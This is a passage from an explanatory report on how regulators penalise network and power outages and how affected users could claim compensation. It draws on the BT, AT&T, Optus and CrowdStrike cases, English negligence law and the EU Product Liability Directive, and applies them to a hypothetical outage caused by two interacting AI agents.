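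AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did. One employee made the error and another loaded it into the network. The FCC inferred that AT&T had no adequate control to ensure that changes were approved before they were loaded. It also criticised the laboratory tests, which missed the error, and the checks after installation, which were inadequate if AT&T carried them out at all. AT&T has since changed its procedures so that maintenance can't go ahead until someone confirms the peer review. An operator could apply the same restriction to an agent's login.

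The FCC's public safety staff referred the outage to the agency's Enforcement Bureau for possible breaches of the reporting and 911 rules. RCR Wireless News' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice* reported in August 2024 that no penalty had followed, and there appears to have been none since.

That November the FCC reminded the whole industry of practices that could have prevented or limited the outage. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) recommends testing changes in a laboratory that simulates the network and its load, checking the results afterwards, and having a written plan for undoing the changes. The notice encourages these practices without creating a new rule, and it states that each had existed for almost a decade or more. An operator that lets an agent skip them would be departing from long-standing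 advice.

### Slow recovery

BT's fine of £17.5 million is the clearest example of a regulator penalising poor preparation instead of the original error. BT connects emergency calls throughout the UK. On 25 June 2023 a configuration error in a file on its server made call handlers' systems restart whenever a call arrived. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) describes what happened next:

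1. BT couldn't find the cause, so after about an hour it tried to switch to its backup system.
2. The switch failed because the instructions were poor and the team didn't know the process. A partial disruption became a total outage.
3. A later attempt succeeded, but the backup struggled with the number of calls, and normal service returned only after ten and a half hours.

Nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed. The emergency authorities confirmed no serious harm, but Ofcom treated the potential harm as "extremely significant". An operator therefore can't count on a lenient penalty just because no serious harm was confirmed.

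Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) found that BT breached section 105A of the Communications Act and the 2022 security regulations by failing to prepare. BT lacked tested procedures for identifying and assessing a failure, as well as an adequate backup. Ofcom did not count the faulty file itself as a third failure. The duty applied even though there was no attacker, so Ofcom could also apply it to an agent's mistake.

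The fine would have been £25 million without the 30% discount BT received for admitting liability and settling. Ofcom also took into account that BT reported the outage itself, cooperated and fixed the problems. Ofcom had considered the stricter duty to take "all necessary measures" for emergency calls but chose not to pursue a finding on it, so the case doesn't establish how strict that duty is.

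Rogers had an even slower recovery. Its engineers reached their equipment through a management network that depended on the network that had crashed. Their phones ran on Rogers too, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because Rogers had made several changes that night and they first suspected the wrong one. An operator whose agents make hundreds of changes an hour would have many more to check, and would need a good audit trail to narrow them down.

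AT&T engineers removed the faulty equipment within about two hours, but millions of phones then tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Full recovery took at least 12 hours. The FCC faulted AT&T for setting up protect mode, in which software cuts off service to protect the network, without preparing for the congestion that would follow. On this reasoning, operators may let software cut off service, but they also have to plan for restoring it.

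### Failed emergency calls

Australia's regulator, ACMA, has focused more on emergency calls than on how an outage began. On 8 November 2023, the network of Optus, the country's second-largest operator, failed nationwide. Optus told a Senate inquiry that about 90 routers had disconnected themselves when a flood of routing information exceeded the manufacturer's default safety limits. In *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024), ACMA nevertheless attributed the outage to failures in how Optus managed its network, and considered it preventable.

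Optus was penalised more than A$12 million in total for breaching the emergency-call rules. It had left 2,145 people without access to Triple Zero, and then failed to make 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call. The second failure happened after the network was back, and Optus could have avoided it whatever had caused the outage.

Telstra, the largest Australian operator, also paid a penalty over a faulty fallback. On 1 March 2024, a disruption prevented its Triple Zero centre from transferring calls normally for 90 minutes. Staff used a list of backup phone numbers, but several were wrong, and 127 calls never reached the emergency services. ACMA's *Telstra pays $3 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) reports 473 breaches. As with the midnight inventory that the routing agent uses in the example outage, nobody had checked that the list was still correct.

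#### The second Optus outage

Optus suffered another failure on 18 September 2025, this time during a firewall upgrade. Information Age reports that more than 450 Triple Zero calls failed over almost 14 hours, and links the outage to two deaths. iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* links it to four. The chief executive, Stephen Rue, blamed human error, according to SBS News' *Optus to pay $100m fine for sales practices targeting vulnerable Australians*. (The fine in that headline is unrelated.)

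On 30 July 2026 ACMA took Optus to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 contraventions of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the right destination. That is about twice the number of failed calls that Information Age reports, probably because one failed call can breach both duties.

The court can impose up to A$250,000 for each contravention, or about A$251 million in total. The maximum is now far higher, but the outage presumably came too early for the increase to apply. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, and Optus (2026) told investors that it couldn't estimate the penalty. ACMA said it went to court partly because another major outage came so soon after the first, so an operator whose agent repeats a known failure can expect a harsher response the second time.

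#### What a failed call costs

The table compares the number of failed calls with the penalties. It includes a smaller AT&T outage from August 2023, separate from the nationwide one.

| Outage | Failed emergency calls | Penalty | Penalty per failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT, June 2023 | Nearly 14,000 | £17.5 million | About £1,250 |
| AT&T, August 2023 | Over 400 | $950,000 | About $2,400 |
| Optus, November 2023 | 2,145 people without access | Over A$12 million, including missed welfare checks | About A$5,600 per person |
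| AT&T, February 2024 | Over 25,000 | None known | – |
| Telstra, March 2024 | 127 | Over A$3 million | About A$23,600 |
| Optus, September 2025 | Over 450 | Court yet to decide | – |

Even allowing for exchange rates, Telstra paid several times as much per failed call as BT. AT&T has paid for an outage that blocked about 400 emergency calls but is not known to have paid for one that blocked 25,000. The number of failed calls therefore predicts the fine poorly. The fine depends more on which rule the operator broke, whether the regulator counts each call as a breach, and how well the operator had prepared.

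### Late notices

In August 2023, AT&T lost service for an hour and 14 minutes in parts of Illinois, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin. The FCC investigated whether the company had failed to deliver 911 calls and to notify the call centres in time. AT&T settled by paying $950,000 and accepting a three-year compliance plan (FCC, *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC*, 2024).

Late outage notices can cost an operator more than failed emergency calls. In 2024 Charter, a US cable company, agreed to pay $15 million over its compliance with outage-notification rules, while Verizon paid $1.05 million for failing to deliver 911 calls during an outage in six states, according to TelecomLead's *AT&T agrees to $950,000 settlement with FCC over 911 outage*. These were settlements, so the amounts also reflect negotiation. But an operator can usually send a notice on time even before it has repaired its network,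 so lateness is hard to excuse.

Rogers told the companies that run Canada's 911 networks about its outage almost four hours after it began. No Canadian rule required it to notify them, but Xona Partners still criticised the delay. It rejected the explanation that the control centre had lost its connections, because Rogers could have had someone elsewhere notify them. An operator whose night-shift engineer is busy trying to stop an agent could do the same.

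### Blaming software or a supplier

None of these operators is known to have avoided a penalty by blaming its software or a supplier. AT&T's protect mode disconnected every phone without a human decision, yet the FCC described the causes of the outage as "all attributable to AT&T Mobility". The FCC treated the automatic response as part of AT&T's network, and would have little reason to treat an AI agent differently.

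A contractor's mistake hasn't been much of an excuse either. In the August 2023 outage, a contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of AT&T's network, and AT&T's system didn't adjust to the loss. AT&T still paid the penalty and had to carry out the compliance plan. The FCC's order doesn't address whether AT&T recovered any money from the contractor.

KCOM is a small operator based in the English city of Hull. In December 2015, flooding disabled a BT exchange in York that all emergency calls from KCOM's Hull customers had to pass through. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision under section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) found KCOM in breach of its own emergency-call duty, and Ofcom fined the company £900,000. KCOM did not control the flood or the exchange, but it could have arranged a second route. An operator that relies on one supplier's routing agent, with no other way to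 connect emergency calls, is in a similar position.

Rogers also pointed to differences between its two makes of router. Xona Partners warned against treating these differences as an incompatibility, since operators worldwide combine the same equipment successfully. It attributed the outage to the deleted filter and the missing overload protection, both under Rogers' control.

This record is biased because regulators publish cases in which they find a breach and say much less about those they drop. If an operator persuaded a regulator to blame its supplier, the case might not appear in the public record. The known cases don't prove that blaming a supplier never works, but they give an operator no precedent to cite.

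### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and power plants disconnected one after another. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that conventional power plants had failed to control the voltage as the rules required. The generating companies replied that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants able to do so. A speaker told a parliamentary inquiry that companies including Iberdrola had warned Red Eléctrica about unusual voltages in the preceding days and on the morning of the blackout, according to the records of Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados.

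On 17 April 2026, Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened a case against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and 19 cases over power plants belonging to companies including Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). It announced a second round a week later. In one of the later cases, the CNMC accuses Iberdrola of a "very serious" offence in managing its nuclear output, according to Ara's *New disciplinary file for "very serious" offense against Iberdrola* (2026).

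These are still accusations, and no fine appears to have followed. Each case can take 9 to 18 months, depending on how serious the alleged offence is, so the first round could last until October 2027.

The CNMC also holds that the blackout had a "multifactorial origin" and that the alleged breaches don't by themselves make any company responsible for causing it, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*. A regulator that takes this view can fine a company for breaking an operating rule without first deciding how much each company contributed to the blackout. If a utility's AI agent broke a voltage rule on the day of a blackout, the utility might be fined even if it proved that the blackout would have happened anyway.

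Technical inquiries and penalties can follow separate tracks. The CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), published in March, proposes measures for a more robust grid. A parliamentary committee heard in April that the report is advisory and leaves any breaches to the penalty cases (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The separation is weaker in the United States, where the FCC ended its technical report on AT&T by referring the company for enforcement. An operator should assume that an explanation it gives to engineers may reach the regulator's lawyers.

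### Penalties for individuals

All the telecoms penalties described above fell on companies, though some executives lost their jobs. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin resigned as chief executive of Optus twelve days after the 2023 outage, but no regulator had ordered her to.

The nearest precedent for penalising an individual comes from British banking. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. A sister company, SABIS, had built the system and was to run it with the help of many subcontractors. The data arrived intact, but the system began to fail immediately, and TSB took until December to restore normal service. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

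In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. He relied on SABIS's written confirmation that it was ready without looking closely enough at the basis for it. Abarca received a 30% discount for settling the case.

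The regulator penalised Abarca for accepting a supplier's assurance too easily, although he hadn't written the faulty software or caused any particular failure. A manager could make the same mistake when supplier B promises that its agent is safe to run unattended.

The PRA could act because British rules make banks' most senior managers personally accountable for their areas. Regulators approve these managers, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, but only if it shows that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

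British telecoms law has no equivalent. The 2022 security regulations require operators to give a person or committee at board level responsibility for overseeing security, but Ofcom doesn't approve the appointment, and it fines the provider rather than individuals. The EU's NIS2 directive goes a little further. It makes board members potentially liable and lets authorities seek a temporary ban on a chief executive if an essential entity keeps ignoring orders to correct its failings. A single outage caused by an agent would therefore be very unlikely to lead to a ban.

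### The likely penalty for the example outage

A regulator would probably focus on how the agents were tested and approved, and spend little time on whether the routing agent made a reasonable choice at 02:30. It would find that nobody had tested the two agents together, and that the standing approval let the routing agent move 60,000 users without a second check, much as the "Low" rating let Rogers' deletion go ahead without one. An operator that replied that the agent had moved traffic safely for months would be repeating the reasoning that Xona Partners rejected.

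The operator's next weakness would be its slow recovery, since waking a gateway should take a few minutes and the outage lasted 95 minutes. Under the approach Ofcom took with BT, the operator would need to show that it had a tested procedure for stopping an agent and undoing its changes, and that the night shift had practised it.

The fine would probably be much smaller than BT's. In the UK, KCOM's £900,000 fine is a better guide because it concerned a smaller operator that had overlooked a single point of failure, although Ofcom decided that case under older rules. In the United States, given the twelve failed 911 calls and any late notice, the settlement would probably be similar to AT&T's $950,000, or smaller.

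In Australia, twelve calls could mean 24 breaches if each one broke both duties. Telstra paid about A$6,300 per breach, so the total penalty at that rate would be roughly A$150,000. That is probably too low, because the maximum penalty has risen sharply since Telstra's case. The estimate also assumes that the operator checks on all twelve callers, one of whom is injured, once service returns. Each missed check could be a further breach.

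A telecoms regulator probably wouldn't fine the manager who signed both standing approvals, but a senior manager at a British bank who did the same could be fined. The bank manager would need evidence that they had asked, before signing, how the two agents might interact.

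## Deciding who compensates users and businesses

Fines go to the state, so people who lost money or were harmed in an outage have to claim compensation separately, and most will get little. Business customers usually receive a small credit, and firms without a contract with the operator usually receive nothing for lost sales. An injured person has a better claim. No court appears to have decided a compensation claim over an outage caused by an AI agent, so the precedents are cases about human error and older technology.

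### Service credits and caps

A lawyer would read the contract first. Many business contracts include a service-level agreement. Suppose a courier company pays the operator in the example outage €2,000 a month, with a promise of 99.9% availability and a 10% credit if the operator misses it. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes:

(43,200 − 95) ÷ 43,200 = 99.78%

The promise allows about 43 minutes of lost service and the outage lasted 95, so the company gets €200, even if its drivers' terminals stopped working and it lost €30,000 on missed deliveries.

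Households tend to do worse, because consumer mobile contracts seldom promise a level of availability. A refund on a €20 monthly fee, in proportion to the lost time, would be about four cents. In the UK, Ofcom's automatic compensation scheme covers landlines and fixed broadband but not mobile service. British electricity customers can get a fixed payment for a power cut, but only after at least 12 hours.

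The operator might dispute even the €200. Service-level agreements often exclude planned maintenance, which usually happens at night, as this outage did. The exclusion should not apply here, because nobody planned the routing agent's change or warned customers about it. A force majeure clause, which excuses events outside a company's control, is an even weaker defence because the operator's own agent made the change.

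To recover more than the credit, the courier company would have to overcome other contract terms. These typically make the credit its only remedy, exclude lost profits, and cap the operator's total liability, often at a year's fees. Here that cap would be €24,000.

| Terms that a court enforces | What the company recovers of its €30,000 |
|---|---|
| All three | €200 |
| The exclusion of lost profits and the cap | Little or nothing beyond the credit |
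| The cap alone | €24,000 |
| None | €30,000, if it can prove the loss and a breach of contract |

### When gross negligence defeats a cap

Gross negligence is carelessness so serious that some legal systems won't let a contract exclude liability for it. German law stops companies from excluding this liability in their standard terms. New York courts won't enforce an exclusion if the company showed reckless indifference to other people's rights. English law has no such general rule, but judges can strike down an unreasonable exclusion in standard terms, and they interpret "gross negligence" when a contract uses the term.

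The New York City blackout of July 1977 provides a precedent. Lightning started it, and Consolidated Edison's terms of supply protected the utility from claims for ordinary negligence. A grocery company sued over spoiled food and lost business, and the jury found gross negligence. New York's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). The evidence included the control room's failure to disconnect some customers in time to save the rest of the grid. A company's poor response to a failure can therefore be grossly negligent even if the company did nothing to start it.

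The leading current case is *Delta v. CrowdStrike*. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a defective software update that crashed computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and is claiming about $500 million. The update was ordinary software released by people, and no AI agent was involved.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, of a Georgia state court, let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta's most important allegation, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, was that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer". Ellerbe had to interpret the allegations in Delta's favor at that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish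 that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

Ellerbe also allowed a claim for computer trespass but dismissed the claims for product liability and deceptive business practices. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. If so, Delta could prove gross negligence and still recover only a small part of its loss. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, lists the lawsuit among the claims against the company. The case does not appear to have reached a settlement or final judgment.

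The courier company could make an argument like Delta's, because one joint rehearsal of the two agents might have exposed the conflict. It would probably still fail to prove gross negligence, because the operator had approval procedures and overlooked one interaction between the agents, which looks more like ordinary carelessness. The claim would be much stronger if an earlier outage or an engineer's warning had alerted the operator to the conflict.

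### Negligence and lost money

A person without a contract can sue in negligence, but must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused a foreseeable loss. For outages, the main obstacle is the rule against recovering pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is the standard English case. Contractors digging up a road cut the cable that supplied a steel factory, and the power was off for over 14 hours. The factory claimed three sums:

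- £368 for metal that was in the furnace and lost value
- £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal
- £1,767 for the profit on four more batches that it could have melted during the power cut

The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400, a total of £768. It allowed the £400 because that loss resulted from physical damage to the metal, and it refused the £1,767 because that loss resulted only from the power cut.

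Lord Denning, one of the judges, gave practical reasons for the rule. Power cuts happen, most people put up with them, and firms that can't may buy a generator or insurance. If everyone could sue over lost business, there might be no end to the claims. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented because the £1,767 loss was as foreseeable as the rest and followed as directly from the contractors' carelessness. The dissent is more logical, since the same carelessness caused both losses, but it doesn't address Denning's concern about how many claims a city-wide outage could produce.

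On these rules, a restaurant that lost orders because the courier company couldn't deliver them has no claim in negligence. There are exceptions, mainly where the defendant took on a specific responsibility towards the claimant, such as by giving professional advice, but selling a mobile service on standard terms is unlikely to qualify. A firm whose refrigerated stock spoiled because a temperature alarm relied on the mobile network has a better chance because it suffered property damage, but it would still have to show that the operator owed it a duty.

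Insurance doesn't always cover uncompensated losses as easily as Denning supposed. United Airlines is in a dispute with its cyber insurer over losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The insurer told a court that third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

#### People who aren't customers

Even an injured person can lose a claim against a utility if they have no contract with it for the electricity involved. During the 1977 blackout, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark stairs of his building while going to the basement for water. He paid Consolidated Edison for the electricity in his apartment, but his landlord paid for the lighting on the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the utility owed him no duty on the stairs, although courts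 had already found it grossly negligent. The majority wanted to keep liability within "controllable limits". Judge Meyer dissented, objecting that the utility hadn't shown that paying such claims would be ruinous.

Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike directly also lost, but for a reason specific to aviation. CrowdStrike reported that a federal court had dismissed their class action because a federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. In May, the Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed what appears to be the same decision, in an unpublished ruling that gave no reasons. The case therefore offers little guidance on claims by people affected by a network outage.

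### The injured emergency caller

The caller in the example has suffered a physical injury, so *Spartan Steel* doesn't bar the claim. British law also prevents the operator from using a contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. A caller who earned €3,000 a month and missed two months' work could claim the lost €6,000 as part of the injury, even though the courier company's lost income counts as pure economic loss.

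The caller still has to prove two difficult points. The first is that the delay caused the injury. If the ambulance would have come too late even without the delay, the claim fails. If earlier treatment would have prevented half the harm, only that half is in dispute. Proving this takes medical evidence, which gateway logs don't contain.

The caller would also have to prove that the operator owed them a duty of care. English courts are reluctant to make anyone pay for failing to protect a person from harm caused by someone or something else. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty in negligence to a woman who had called 999 shortly before her former partner killed her. An operator could argue that it, too, merely failed to help. The caller could reply that the operator's own agent took away a working emergency line by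 moving traffic off a healthy gateway. That reply seems persuasive, but a court would still have to accept it.

In the United States, the caller may have to prove more than ordinary negligence. Federal law gives mobile carriers at least as much protection from liability over 911 calls as a state gives its local telephone companies. In Texas, for example, a provider of 911 service is liable only for gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct. The caller could face much the same test there as the courier company.

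### Suing over a breach of security duties

In Britain, section 105W of the *Communications Act 2003*, *Civil liability for breach of security duties*, also lets people sue a provider for breaching its duties under sections 105A to 105D to prevent and respond to failures. The provider owes those duties "to every person who may be affected", so the claimant needn't be a customer. The Act counts anything that compromises availability as a security compromise, so an outage that an agent causes can be grounds for a claim.

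A claim would take these steps:

1. Ofcom must consent to the lawsuit, and it can attach conditions.
2. The claimant must prove that the operator breached a duty, for example by failing to take appropriate and proportionate measures to reduce the risk.
3. The claimant must prove that the breach caused "loss or damage".
4. The operator escapes liability if it shows that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence.

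The words "loss or damage" contain no exception for pure economic loss. The restaurant that cannot recover under *Spartan Steel* may therefore have a claim under section 105W, though a court could interpret the words more narrowly. The restaurant could be in a better position than the courier company, whose contract might cap claims under the statute too.

In the example outage, the missing check between the agents would weaken the operator's defence under the fourth step. Section 105W also covers the duty in section 105J to inform users about certain security risks, but not the duty to report to Ofcom, so a late report wouldn't support a claim by itself. A claimant can sue somebody who deliberately caused the operator to breach its duty, such as a hacker who manipulated the agent, but an innocent mistake by supplier B doesn't meet that test.

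Section 104 of the *Communications Act 2003* may also help the injured caller. As originally enacted, it made compliance with the regulatory conditions a duty owed to the people affected by a breach. One current condition requires "all necessary measures" to keep emergency calls available.

No court appears to have decided a claim under section 105W, and the need for Ofcom's consent may deter people with small losses. Such a claim is still the most promising route to compensation for someone whose only loss is money.

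### What the agent changes in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body with government backing, published a 130-page statement on liability for AI in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended. The statement isn't law, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the 2026 statement.

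The statement starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality. It can't own money, so nobody can sue it. It also can't commit a legal wrong for which someone else is vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee's careless driving. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains this point for lawyers who represent injured people. The caller would have to show that the operator or one of its staff was careless. If the manager signed the standing approvals without asking how the agents might interact, the operator could be vicariously liable for the manager's carelessness.

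Some duties are "non-delegable": the party that owes them is liable even if it was careful and someone else was at fault. The taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to its staff and a hospital's duty to its patients. An NHS trust could therefore be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool that it bought and checked properly, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. If a court recognised such a duty for emergency calls, the operator could not avoid liability by showing good governance. That would be a large step, because a telephone company doesn't take callers into its care as a hospital does its patients.

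#### The standard of care

In a negligence claim, a court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in its position. The taskforce expects judges to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how the defendant tested it. NGMN's guidance would therefore count against an operator that never tested its agents together, in a civil court as well as with the regulator.

Matthias's argument that nobody can predict a learning machine also bears on compensation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's answer that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The exception depends on the kind of act, and a conflict between the two agents was foreseeable even if the choice of gateway 2 was not.

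The taskforce is less confident about highly autonomous systems. It accepts, A&O Shearman notes, that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for them without developing the law. It also thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it couldn't foresee or that others tested poorly. The injured caller would therefore do better to sue the operator or supplier B than the model's developer.

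A defendant can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce discusses professionals, such as a radiologist who fails to use a tool that would have found a cancer. The same reasoning could extend to network operators, so an operator can't be sure of avoiding liability by refusing to use agents. If most operators used monitoring agents that found a sleeping gateway within five minutes, an operator whose engineers searched for 95 minutes would have to explain why it hadn't used one.

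#### Proving the cause in court

Courts ordinarily apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The taskforce thinks this test usually works for AI. A court applying it would need the kind of analysis described in "Working out what caused the outage".

Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. If an operator deleted its logs early or never saved what the routing agent had read, a judge could draw inferences against the operator or treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

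The final version of the statement also discusses "material contribution". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes this as a rule for cases in which several careless parties contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Suppose five companies' agents each added some congestion until emergency calls failed, and the calls would still have failed if any one agent had added none. Each company could be liable under this rule, although the usual test might clear all five.

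Damages can also fall if the claimant was partly at fault. A business that ignored the operator's warnings, or kept using a service after it saw errors, could lose part of its award. The operator would seem to have a weak argument for blaming a courier company with no backup connection, because customers pay for 99.9% availability partly to avoid buying a second service.

The statement mainly explains how to apply existing negligence law to AI, and that law includes the rule in *Spartan Steel*. It therefore helps the injured caller much more than the courier company.

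### California's law and the FTC

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The rule covers everyone from the model's developer to the operator.

Its effect is narrower than it first sounds, because FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The operator couldn't deny responsibility on the grounds that the agent caused the outage. A capable lawyer would instead argue that no careful operator would have foreseen the outage and that supplier B was mostly at fault.

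The law also creates no new right to recover lost income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that businesses near a months-long gas leak could not recover purely economic losses. A shop that lost sales in an outage would face the same obstacle, whether an AI agent or an engineer caused the outage.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view of the excuse on 25 September 2026, when he criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people. In his view, a tool that follows its user's instructions isn't the problem. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, also reports Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story", and expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised an agent and within what limits.

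The comparison with a tool fits the example outage imperfectly, because the operator told the routing agent to manage traffic but nobody told it to use gateway 2. Still, the operator set the agent's aim and permissions, and these matter more to the operator's responsibility than the choice of gateway.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson's remarks have no legal force. They would also do little for people who lost service, because the FTC's main statute doesn't let individuals sue, and it exempts telephone companies acting as common carriers. The FTC could more easily investigate the AI agent's supplier for misleading customers about what its product could do.

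### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to give injured people a stronger claim against software suppliers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) says the directive reflects a different regulatory philosophy from the UK statement. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, whereas a claimant in negligence must show that somebody was careless.

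The directive treats software as a product, including software provided over the internet, so an AI agent counts as a product. The UK's equivalent law, from 1987, probably doesn't cover an agent supplied purely as software, although the Law Commission is reviewing that law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how other products used with it and its own ability to keep learning may affect it. The caller could argue that a routing agent is unsafe if it moves emergency calls without checking that the destination works. Supplier B would reply that its agent was sound and that the operator gave it an old inventory. The outcome would depend partly on whether supplier B should have expected old data and built in a check.

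Under the directive, the operator is liable as the manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, but not merely because it uses the agent. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can also become liable. The model's developer may have to pay too if a defect in the model made the agent defective, so the caller may have a claim against a developer that would probably not be liable in negligence.

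#### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, can claim. The directive covers:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data, unless it is used for professional purposes

Income that someone loses because of one of these also counts.

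| Claimant | Loss | Can they claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Injured caller | Injury, and two months' wages lost because of it | Yes, after proving the defect and the cause |
| Household | Medicine that spoiled because a fridge alarm relied on the network | Possibly |
| Courier company | €30,000 from missed deliveries | No, it is a company and its loss isn't on the list |
| Self-employed driver | A night's fares | No, the loss doesn't follow from injury or damaged property |

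Large companies have no claim under the directive, and neither do people who lost only income, such as the self-employed driver.

The directive counts electricity as a product, as the old one did. In *Cafpi v Enedis* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that a distribution company that changes the voltage of electricity is its producer. If a grid agent let the voltage rise and destroyed a household's freezer, the household might have a claim against the distribution company without proving carelessness. But if the agent cut off the power, the company would not have delivered a defective product, so the household would need another legal basis for its claim.

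#### Getting the evidence

Few injured callers could explain how an agent chose a gateway. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Supplier B therefore couldn't refuse to produce the 02:30 entry just because it is confidential.

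If a defendant doesn't disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption. An AI agent's supplier could therefore lose a case because of poor records that it might otherwise have won.

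If the operator began using both agents before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive generally applies instead of the new one. The 1985 directive doesn't clearly treat software as a product, so the caller would have to rely mainly on negligence.

### Whether existing law is enough

The argument that existing law suffices is that some person or company chose the agent, gave it permissions and put it to work, so there is always somebody to sue. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK statement, told the Law Gazette that in the real world "there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI". In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

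The argument works well for finding a defendant in the example outage. The operator is easy to identify, and neither contract law nor negligence requires proof that anyone intended harm. Stanciuc also quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". That warning has much less force for an outage than it does under hacking laws, which often require intent.

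The argument is weaker on how much people recover. The credit covers less than 1% of the courier company's €30,000, and the restaurant gets nothing unless section 105W or a similar provision applies. The operator keeps the money its energy-saving agent saves. If the operator bears only a small part of the cost of an outage, it has too little reason to limit what its agents may do. Fines and lost customers add some pressure, but the fine in this example would be modest and none of it would go to the restaurant.

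Lavy acknowledged that people ask about "liability gaps", including harm caused by reasonable use of AI. In such cases, English law usually leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. He also mentioned the difficulty of proving causation, which he considered more theoretical than real. He is probably right for network outages, because gateways and controllers keep their own records.

There is a reasonable case for leaving losses with those who suffer them, because they may be better able to judge the risk and protect themselves. The courier company knows what an hour without service would cost it, and the operator doesn't. A second SIM card from a competing network might cost €20 a month, far less than the operator would charge to insure every customer's business. The case is weaker for people who couldn't have known about the risk or bought protection against it, such as the restaurant that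 had never heard of the courier's operator.

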